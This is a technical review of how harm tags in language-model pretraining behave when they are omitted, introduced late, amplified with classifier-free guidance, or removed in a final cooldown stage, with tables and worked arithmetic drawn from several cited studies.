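Korbak and colleagues found that leaving the tags off 1% of sentences slightly improved capability, measured by divergence from GPT-3, and reduced safety only negligibly, though they give no figures for either effect. They conjecture that GPT-3's text, which has no tags, was unlike the training data when every sentence was tagged, and that leaving a few sentences untagged reduced the mismatch.

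The way they measured divergence makes this plausible. For toxicity and personal data, they put one good token at the start of each GPT-3 text and no tags after that, so every later sentence lacked the tag it would usually have had in training. If 99% of training sentences begin with a tag, a well-trained model gives ordinary words a total probability of 1% at the start of a sentence. Each untagged sentence then adds log(1/0.01) = 4.6 to the divergence. If no tags were left out in training, that probability might be one in a million, and the penalty would be 13.8. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the test format rather than better knowledge of language. The penalty disappears if the researchers blocked the tags during this measurement, as they did when generating text, but they don't mention doing so.

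Omitting the tags from 1% of sentences at random does little to prepare a model for untagged prompts. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the corpus of 3.32 billion tokens has about 130 million sentences, and 1.3 million of them lack a tag. But if each sentence loses its tag independently, three untagged sentences in a row occur only about 130 times in the corpus, so a three-sentence prompt with no tags would look very unusual to the model. Omitting the tags from 1% of whole documents would instead give the model about 33 million tokens of continuous untagged text.

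### Which passages lose their tags

Omission is riskier in a one-sided scheme, where a missing tag would otherwise suggest harmless text. Let k be the tag coverage, and let r, q and s again be the true rate of harm, the classifier's recall and the flagged share. Harmful passages with a tag make up kqr of the corpus, and all passages with a tag make up ks. Subtracting both gives

harm in untagged text = r(1 − kq) / (1 − ks)

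With full coverage, this is the earlier formula for residual harm. The table applies it to the loose cutoff from the example of 20,000 passages, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Coverage | Harmful untagged passages | All untagged passages | Harm in untagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 18,150 | 0.55% |
| 99% | 109 | 18,169 | 0.60% |
| 90% | 190 | 18,335 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 550 | 19,075 | 2.9% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.0% |

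Leaving out 1% of the harm tags has little effect, but leaving out half makes harm five times as common in untagged text, which removes about half the benefit of tagging.

Two-sided schemes, which tag both good and bad text, let developers choose which tags to leave off. If they leave off half of all tags at random, text under the good token is still only 0.55% harmful, but untagged text is 5% harmful, the same as the whole corpus. If they leave off half of the good tags and keep every bad one, untagged text is also only 0.55% harmful. The developers would then have a good token to put in the prompt and a fairly clean default for users who don't add it. Prabhumoye and colleagues came close to this design in their runs with the fewest non-toxic labels, but they measured toxicity in those runs with the non-toxic label in the prompt.

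In a one-sided scheme, leaving out tags also weakens the signal that Safe Beam Search uses. For example, a plainly harmful answer might run for 100 tokens without a warning at a tag density of 5%. With full coverage, about 5 of the 900 flagged harmful passages would have no warning by that point, compared with the 100 that the classifier missed. A well-trained model should therefore assign a probability of about 0.25% to a warning coming next. With half coverage, fewer than 3 of the 450 tagged passages would still have no warning, compared with 550 untagged ones, and the probability falls to about 0.02%. Harmful candidates should still rank above harmless ones, but the model has to learn to distinguish between very small probabilities.

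Leaving tags out more often doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well without them. Higuchi and colleagues left the metadata off half of their artificial sentences, and the models trained with detailed metadata still failed on short untagged prompts. Another option is to remove the metadata for the last part of training, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

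Partial coverage may be enough when the prompt carries a tag. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's 2023 report on its language model PaLM 2 describes good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. They give neither the fraction nor the results, so this doesn't help a developer decide how much of the data to tag.

### Exaggerating the effect of a tag

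If a model can continue text both with and without a tag, classifier-free guidance can steer it more strongly. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the tag and one without it, and the sampling procedure exaggerates the difference. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the labels of a random fraction of images with an empty label, so a single network learned both predictions.

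Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the method to language models. With a good token as the condition, the score for each possible next token x is

log p(x) + γ × [log p(x | good) − log p(x)]

where all the probabilities also depend on the text so far. The procedure then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting γ to 0 ignores the tag, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary generation with the tag. Any value above 1 exaggerates the tag's effect.

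In the street example, the odds of an insult were 300 to 700 without a tag and 30 to 700 with the good tag, so the tag divides the odds by ten. Each unit of γ above 1 divides them by ten again, which lowers the chance of an insult from about 4% at γ = 1 to 0.4% at γ = 2 and 0.04% at γ = 3. Guidance can therefore suppress even insults that the classifier missed and tagged as good. It also suppresses harmless text that is rarer with the good tag than without a tag, such as medical advice that the classifier wrongly flagged.

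Ho and Salimans compared three rates for dropping the label: 10%, 20% and 50%. The highest rate did consistently worse, and the other two did about equally well. With a small amount of guidance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images (lower is better) was 1.55 at the 10% rate, 1.62 at 20% and 1.91 at 50%. They conclude that a model needs only a small part of its capacity for the unlabelled task. *Controllable Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Masked-Autoencoded Style-Rich Representation* (2025) describes dropping speaking-style labels 15% of the time, and *GATS* (2024) describes masking an agent's text instructions only 2% of the time. These rates come from work on images, speech and agents, so they are only a starting point for harm tags.

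Sanchez and colleagues argue that ordinary language models don't need special training for guidance, because they are already trained to continue text with different amounts of context. An input with the prompt removed therefore still resembles their training data. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, guidance with γ = 1.5 raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 73.6% to 81.3%. The argument doesn't apply to a model trained with a tag on every sentence, because its training data included no text without tags.

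Two-sided schemes can avoid the problem without leaving out tags. Sanchez and colleagues also describe "negative prompting", in which the second prediction uses an unwanted prompt instead of none. Developers could use the bad token as that prompt and exaggerate the difference between the good and bad predictions. Ho and Salimans point out that when there are only a few labels, a weighted average of the labelled predictions can replace the unlabelled one. With two tags, this takes two predictions per step, the same as ordinary guidance.

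Guidance nearly doubles the computation needed to generate text. Sanchez and colleagues found that a small guidance strength γ improved accuracy on mathematics problems but a large one reduced it. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance made images less varied. A strict cutoff could worsen this loss of variety in text, because the good token already covers only a narrow part of the corpus.

### Starting after half or nine tenths of pretraining

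If developers train on the whole corpus but start tagging late, the early passages go untagged, so the arithmetic is similar to that of leaving tags out at random. In the loose-cutoff example, starting halfway through training leaves half of the flagged passages without a warning, and harm in untagged text over the whole run is again 2.9%. The order could still matter, because later training can override what the model learned earlier.

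Korbak and colleagues tested late starts with two saved copies of their ordinary models. One copy had trained on 1.66 billion tokens, half of the data, and the other on 2.97 billion, about 90%. The researchers then introduced good and bad tokens and trained the first copy for another 1.66 billion tokens and the second for another 300 million. The late runs used the same batches in the same order as the original runs, but the researchers reset the learning-rate schedule, which determines how strongly each batch changes the model.

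On toxicity, tagging throughout did much better than either late start, although the published comparison is a plot without figures. For personal data, they give the average number of detected pieces per character of generated text:

| When tags were present | Personal data per character | Roughly one piece every |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| Last half | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
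| Last tenth | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

The paper attributes the last score to training on "3.3B tokens", which would be the entire corpus. This is almost certainly a typo for 330 million, since the paper elsewhere gives 300 million or 330 million tokens for the shorter run. It also describes tagging throughout as two to three times as effective as the shorter run, but the two scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

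The late-tagged models were also easier to attack. Korbak and colleagues repeated their ten-round search for prompts that provoke bad output, with a good token before each prompt and the bad token blocked. On the personal data task, the model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one round. Across the tasks, tagging throughout always beat starting 90% of the way through training and tended to beat starting halfway.

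Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of adding new tokens to a partly trained model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and these models had never learned one for either tag. The researchers set each tag's numbers close to the average of all the other tokens, but safety and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens. That is 6% of the longer late run and a third of the shorter one, so the shorter run had little time to recover.

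### Tags only in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues tested an even later start, in which a model had standard pretraining and saw the warning token only during instruction tuning. After further training on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against this model, compared with about 8% against their model with tags in pretraining.

They conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining to last, but the models they compare differ in more than the timing of tags. The first model had also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, which by their figures lowered attack success by 19 percentage points without any tags. They attribute a 22-point gap to the timing of tags. The 8% figure also matches their result with Safe Beam Search, and they don't specify how they generated text from the second model. A fairer test would give both models the same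 rewritten text, refusals and lessons, add tags to the pretraining data of only one, and use the same decoding method for both.

The late tags may even have helped somewhat, since 30% is lower than the 38.8% for standard pretraining without tags. But if the second model used Safe Beam Search, the decoding method could account for some of that difference.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

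Sam and colleagues tested these starting points for the whole *Safety Pretraining* package, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe text before its starting point, and a further model was trained on safe text throughout. So unlike the late starts tested by Korbak and colleagues, theirs didn't expose the model to unlabelled harmful text first.

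The table shows which start was safest in each test:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful text, after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

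They published the attack rates as charts, so the table gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Their descriptions of the third test differ slightly. In the main text they favour starting at about 20% with ordinary decoding, while in a chart's caption they favour 0% or 20%.

Safe Beam Search probably benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn how likely a warning is after each kind of text. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language first, since early safety data could interfere with that learning and teach it only shallow rules. They present both explanations as hypotheses.

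The last row weakens the case for starting early with Safe Beam Search. In that test, an algorithm adjusted a string of text at the end of each request over 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this much better than the one that started at 0%. A developer who expects determined attackers might therefore start later and accept slightly worse results on plain requests.

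Starting early didn't reduce capability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when starting at 0% of pretraining, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with only safe text. The largest difference was on a trivia test, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%, in the same order. Sam and colleagues attribute the results to the high quality of the rewritten text. Safe-only training may also have removed facts that the rewritten text preserved.

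When tags were introduced early, models using ordinary decoding answered slightly more harmless requests. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful.

### Separating the timing from the amount

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging from the start was best, while Sam and colleagues often found that waiting was better. The difference may partly come from how they used the tags when generating text. Korbak and colleagues used the tag directly by putting a good token in the prompt. The closest equivalent in the later study is Safe Beam Search, where starting at 0% was also best except against optimised suffixes. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tag, so the advantage of a later start there could come mostly from the timing of the rewritten text and refusals. The size of the experiments may also matter, since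 starting at 20% still left Sam and colleagues with 480 billion tokens of training, nearly 300 times as many as the longer late run in the earlier study.

In both studies, a later start also means less data with tags. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. With ordinary decoding, the model that started at 0% saw the most safety data but often wasn't the safest, so the amount alone can't explain those results. This argument is weaker for plain requests with Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged data was also the safest.

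Omitting tags at random could separate the effect of when tags appear from the effect of how many there are. Suppose two models train on the same passages in the same order. One gets no tags for the first 60% of training and all of them after that, while the other gets a random 40% of the tags throughout. Both see about the same number of tagged passages, so a clear difference in safety would have to come from when the tags appeared.

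## What does a final training stage without tags do?

A tag cooldown is a final stage of pretraining on text without tags. It follows a much longer stage in which the model learns what the tags mean, and it gives the model practice with untagged prompts, the kind ordinary users send. When the tags were web addresses, a cooldown restored normal performance on untagged prompts, and the addresses still steered the model afterwards. With harm tags, a cooldown would also train the model on harmful text without a warning just before training ends.

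### The MeCo procedure

The most detailed evidence comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, in which Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton University tested a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). The metadata is the name of the website each document came from.

For the first 90% of training, they put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. The model reads this line, but the training objective covers only the document's own tokens. If c is the address and x is the document, this stage pushes up

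log p(x | c)

Korbak and colleagues instead maximized log p(c, x), which also trains the model to predict the tags. Gao and colleagues left the address out of the objective because including it slightly hurt performance in preliminary experiments.

For the last 10% of training, they remove the addresses and train the model to maximise log p(x), as in ordinary pretraining. They use new documents for this stage in their main experiments, so the model doesn't see the same text twice. They don't restart the optimiser, the algorithm that turns prediction errors into changes to the model, so it keeps its running averages from earlier batches. The learning rate also stays on its existing schedule, which rises during the first 5% of training and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

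This schedule limits how much the cooldown can change the model. When the cooldown starts, the learning rate is about 12% of its peak, so the learning rates over the last 10% of the tokens add up to only about 2% of the total for the whole run.

### Cooldown or random omission

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens to compare four ways of arranging the training text. None of the test prompts included an address. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them, both multiple-choice.

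| Training text | Ten-task average | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| Addresses on 90% of the text, mixed at random with plain text | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then plain text | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 |

Training with addresses throughout lowered scores by 5.4 points on average. The two benchmarks in the table account for about three quarters of this loss, and the other eight fell by an average of 1.6 points. With a cooldown, the CommonsenseQA score returned to within a point of the ordinary model's. The cooldown ran at a very low learning rate, so the model had probably already learned most of what it needed and mainly lacked practice with plain documents.

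Random mixing worked almost as well as a cooldown. The gap of 0.3 points is a net difference of 30 questions out of 10,000, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the variation between runs, they took the ordinary model at 90% of training and finished training it on three different sets of text, which gave averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Fully separate runs could differ more, because these three shared the first 90% of training. There is strong evidence that a model needs some plain text, but only weak evidence that it should come last.

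A longer cooldown didn't help. The average was 56.7 with a cooldown of 10%, 56.8 with 20% and 56.2 with 30%. Gao and colleagues chose 10% for simplicity and warn that the best length could depend on the model's size, the number of training tokens and the corpus. They didn't study how the method interacts with post-training, which matters for chat models. Fine-tuning on conversations without addresses also trains a model on untagged text, so it might partly replace a cooldown or weaken what the model learned from the addresses.

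### Would harm tags speed up training too?

MeCo more than repaired the damage from the addresses. The model with a cooldown matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. Gao and colleagues found some improvement on all three web corpora they tried and at every size from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the smallest model improved by only 0.2 points.

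Harm tags probably wouldn't bring the same benefit. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so the addresses only had to mark which documents belonged together. When they kept just the ending of the address, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2, half a point above ordinary pretraining.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model with detailed metadata needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion, while coarse metadata made no noticeable difference. A good or bad tag is about as coarse as metadata can be, since it sorts the corpus into two groups. Neither study tested harm tags, but adding a cooldown to a tagged run will probably preserve capability rather than improve it.

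Average prediction error is a poor way to check whether a cooldown has worked. Gao and colleagues measured it as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 with ordinary pretraining, although MeCo had the higher benchmark average. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens had a perplexity of 12.9 but the same benchmark average as MeCo. A change in how a model responds to a few hostile prompts would be even harder to detect in an average over mostly harmless text.

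### Steering the model after a cooldown

A cooldown that erased the meaning of the tags would be of little use for safety. Gao and colleagues tested whether addresses still worked after a cooldown, using the same toxicity test as Korbak and colleagues. Prompting the model with the address en.wikipedia.org made toxic text several times less likely than giving it no prompt, even though its last 16 billion training tokens had no addresses.

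The Wikipedia address also lowered toxicity in the ordinary model, but by less. Ordinary web text is full of web addresses, so that model could have learned something about them without special training. A harm tag, by contrast, is a new token with no meaning outside the tagged data, so the relevant result for harm tags is the additional reduction with MeCo, which must come from the stage with addresses.

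Addresses also affected accuracy after the cooldown. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

There is some reason to expect a good token to keep its effect through a cooldown at least as well, because the model trains on far more examples of it. In most two-sided schemes, the good token comes before most of the text, whereas Wikipedia, the most common source in the corpus, supplied only about 0.26% of the documents.

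However, the Wikipedia address also changes what the model writes about. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults, so toxicity would fall even if the model had learned nothing specific about harm. A good token has to distinguish a polite forum post from an abusive one on the same subject. That distinction is subtler, and a cooldown might erase it more easily. Gao and colleagues compared the finished model with an ordinary one but not with the same model before its cooldown, so their results don't show how much the cooldown weakened the steering.

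### Harmful text in a raw cooldown

In MeCo, the cooldown text, which has no URLs attached, is a fair sample of what the developers want the model to write when the prompt has no URL. That isn't true of harm tagging, because developers tag harmful text so that the model won't imitate it by default.

Suppose a run of 100 billion tokens uses one-sided tagging for the first 90 billion and a cooldown on raw text for the last 10 billion. If 5% of the corpus is harmful, the cooldown contains 0.5 billion tokens of untagged harmful text. A classifier with the loose cutoff from the earlier example misses a tenth of harmful text, so the first 90 billion tokens contain 0.45 billion tokens of untagged harmful text. The cooldown therefore more than doubles the amount of untagged harmful text the model trains on.

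Over the whole run, about 1.0% of untagged text is harmful, the same as if the developers had left off a random tenth of the warnings. Here, though, the share rises from 0.55% in the first stage to 5% in the cooldown. A model that adapted fully to the cooldown would treat an untagged prompt as an ordinary model does, so the absence of a warning would no longer provide any protection.

How far a real model would move towards that ordinary default is unknown. The low learning rate suggests that it wouldn't move far. But the cooldown in MeCo ran at the same low rate, and the model with the cooldown scored 27 points higher on CommonsenseQA than the model trained with addresses throughout. A cooldown strong enough to restore normal answers may also restore normal toxicity.

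With one-sided tagging, developers have little reason to take this risk. At the loose cutoff, about 91% of the text is never tagged, so the model already trains on plenty of plain text. A cooldown makes more sense after two-sided tagging of the whole corpus, because the model would otherwise never train on untagged text. If the cooldown text is raw, the model should then behave like an ordinary model on untagged prompts, and only prompts with the good token would be protected.

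### Changing the cooldown text

Instead of using raw text for the cooldown, developers can remove the flagged passages, or keep the tags on those passages and leave everything else plain. The table compares these options for 10 billion tokens of raw text, using the loose cutoff. The last column gives the chance that an untagged prompt belongs to a harmful passage, according to a model that has adapted fully to the cooldown. The prompt has a hostile opening that is 30 times as common in harmful text as in harmless text.

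| Cooldown text | Untagged tokens | Harmful tokens among them | Harmful share | Chance of a harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 billion | 0.5 billion | 5% | 61% |
| Flagged text removed | 9.1 billion | 0.05 billion | 0.55% | 14% |
| Tags on flagged text only | 9.1 billion | 0.05 billion | 0.55% | 14% |

The last row assumes that a bad tag opens every flagged passage. With scattered warnings, the chance is 41% for an opening of 20 tokens, as in the earlier example. Removing flagged text avoids this problem because the flagged passages are absent altogether. (With one-sided tagging, keeping the tags on flagged text means having no cooldown at all.)

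Removing flagged text also lets developers use a different cutoff in the cooldown. Suppose they tagged the first 90% of the corpus at the strict cutoff to avoid labelling harmless pages as harmful. If they filtered the cooldown at the same cutoff, more harmful text would remain, and the last column would show 39% instead of 14%. They could use the loose cutoff for the cooldown alone. They would need about 11 billion raw tokens to get 10 billion clean ones, which is only a little extra text, and the model would already have learned from the flagged text in the first stage.

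However, the loose cutoff also removes 5% of the harmless text. If much of this is medical advice or news about violence, the model gets no untagged practice with those subjects at the end of training. Replacing flagged passages with safer versions could help. Maini and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite harmful pages so that each sentence is safe on its own and sensitive ideas come with an explanation. For example, the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Including text like this in a cooldown would show the model how to handle a grim subject when there is no tag.

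Keeping tags on flagged text lets the model continue learning the connection between the tag and harmful text until the end of training. This helps most if the developers plan to use the bad tag later, for example in Safe Beam Search. This approach also keeps the flagged text in training, so the model can go on learning from it.

Maini and colleagues trained a tagged model further on mathematics, which gives a rough idea of what harmless, untagged text does to such a model. Safe Beam Search still worked much better than ordinary decoding afterwards, so the model could probably still predict warnings. But attacks under ordinary decoding succeeded far more often than before the mathematics training, so a harmless final stage doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe by default. This training is only loosely comparable to a cooldown, since it came after instruction tuning and covered only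 one subject.

A limited search found no test of a cooldown with harm tags in a larger model, and no comparison of raw, filtered and tag-keeping cooldowns at any size. Developers could make that comparison without three complete training runs by starting all three cooldowns from the same tagged model. Gao and colleagues similarly started separate cooldowns from several points in one run. With 144 billion tokens of tagged training and three cooldowns of 16 billion each, the total would be 192 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for three complete runs. At the speed Gao and colleagues report for their 1.6-billion-parameter model, training on 192 billion tokens would take about 1,840 hours on a single H100 AI chip, or a little over two days on 32 of them.

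### Ordinary training after tagged training

The closest safety experiment is a small one by Korbak and colleagues, on the toxicity task. They trained a model with good and bad tags for 1.6 billion tokens and then switched to ordinary training. They plotted its toxicity score over time beside that of a late-start model, which had ordinary training first and tags second. They give no scores for this comparison in the text and draw no conclusion from it, so it doesn't provide a figure for how quickly ordinary training undoes the effect of tags.

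The design also differs from a cooldown in ways that should make the tags easier to forget. The ordinary stage took up about half of the training instead of a tenth. Korbak and colleagues also restarted the learning-rate schedule in their two-stage experiments, and they list the same learning rate for ordinary training in the second stage as for ordinary pretraining from scratch. MeCo's cooldown runs at roughly a tenth of the peak rate. If toxicity rose sharply after the switch in this experiment, a short cooldown could still do much less harm.

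The meaning of the toxicity score depends on whether they started generation from a good token. They generally did this for models with tagged training and used no tag for ordinary models, but this model had both kinds of training. Without a tag, the score would measure the model's default behavior and should approach the ordinary model's score as the model adapts to raw text. With a good token, it would measure whether the tag still works. A developer would want both scores, because a cooldown on raw text could worsen the default even if the good token still works.

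Korbak and colleagues also cite research showing that large language models resist forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size. From this, they argue against relying on fine-tuning, since a model that has learned harmful habits will tend to keep them. The same resistance could help a model retain what it learned about a tag through a cooldown. If so, today's large models would retain it longer than the 124-million-parameter model Korbak and colleagues used.

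### When to stop training the model to predict the tag

A cooldown can also weaken a model's ability to predict tags. After one-sided tagging at a density of 5%, the model assigns a warning a probability of 5% in plainly harmful text, but the probability that minimizes loss in a raw cooldown is zero. The training pressure to lower it is small, because keeping it at 5% adds only log(1/0.95) = 0.05 to the loss at each token, compared with an average loss of about 2.6 in the MeCo models. Safe Beam Search might therefore keep working for a while, especially since it needs only the ranking of the candidates.

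The pressure to stop predicting tags is much stronger in a two-sided scheme that trains the model to predict a tag before nearly every sentence. In a cooldown without tags, that model initially makes a large error at the start of every sentence, so it should quickly learn to stop predicting them. This is useful if the developers don't want it to generate tags.

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a different schedule, which keeps the metadata but changes the training objective. The model has 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for each token. StepFun, an AI company, put a readable description before each training example, giving its type, language, domain and source. At first the model learned to predict both the description c and the text x. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun left the description in place but stopped training the model to predict it:

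log p(c, x) for the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then log p(x | c)

The switch came about 22% of the way through roughly 17.6 trillion tokens of pretraining. StepFun suggests that the model had learned to use the descriptions by then, so further training could focus on the text. This is a hypothesis, and StepFun reports no comparison with a model that had no descriptions or one that kept predicting them.

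StepFun doesn't mention a later training stage without the descriptions, so its model isn't an example of a tag cooldown. The pretrained model still scored 85.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the published prompt for that test contains no description. If StepFun kept the descriptions until the end of pretraining, then a large model can skip the cooldown and still perform well on prompts without them. We don't know whether a cooldown would have raised the score.

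With scattered warnings, this schedule would lower the probability of a warning everywhere, including in harmful passages, much as a raw cooldown does. The warnings would stay in the text, but the model would no longer be trained to predict them, so the correct next token at every position that still counts towards the objective would be an ordinary word. Developers who want to use Safe Beam Search would have to keep training the model to predict warnings until the end of pretraining.

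This problem wouldn't arise in a two-sided scheme with a tag before every sentence. The model wouldn't be trained to predict anything at the positions where tags occur, so training wouldn't directly raise or lower the tags' probabilities there. The model would still learn what each tag indicates about the next sentence, which is enough for a developer to steer it with a good token in the prompt.
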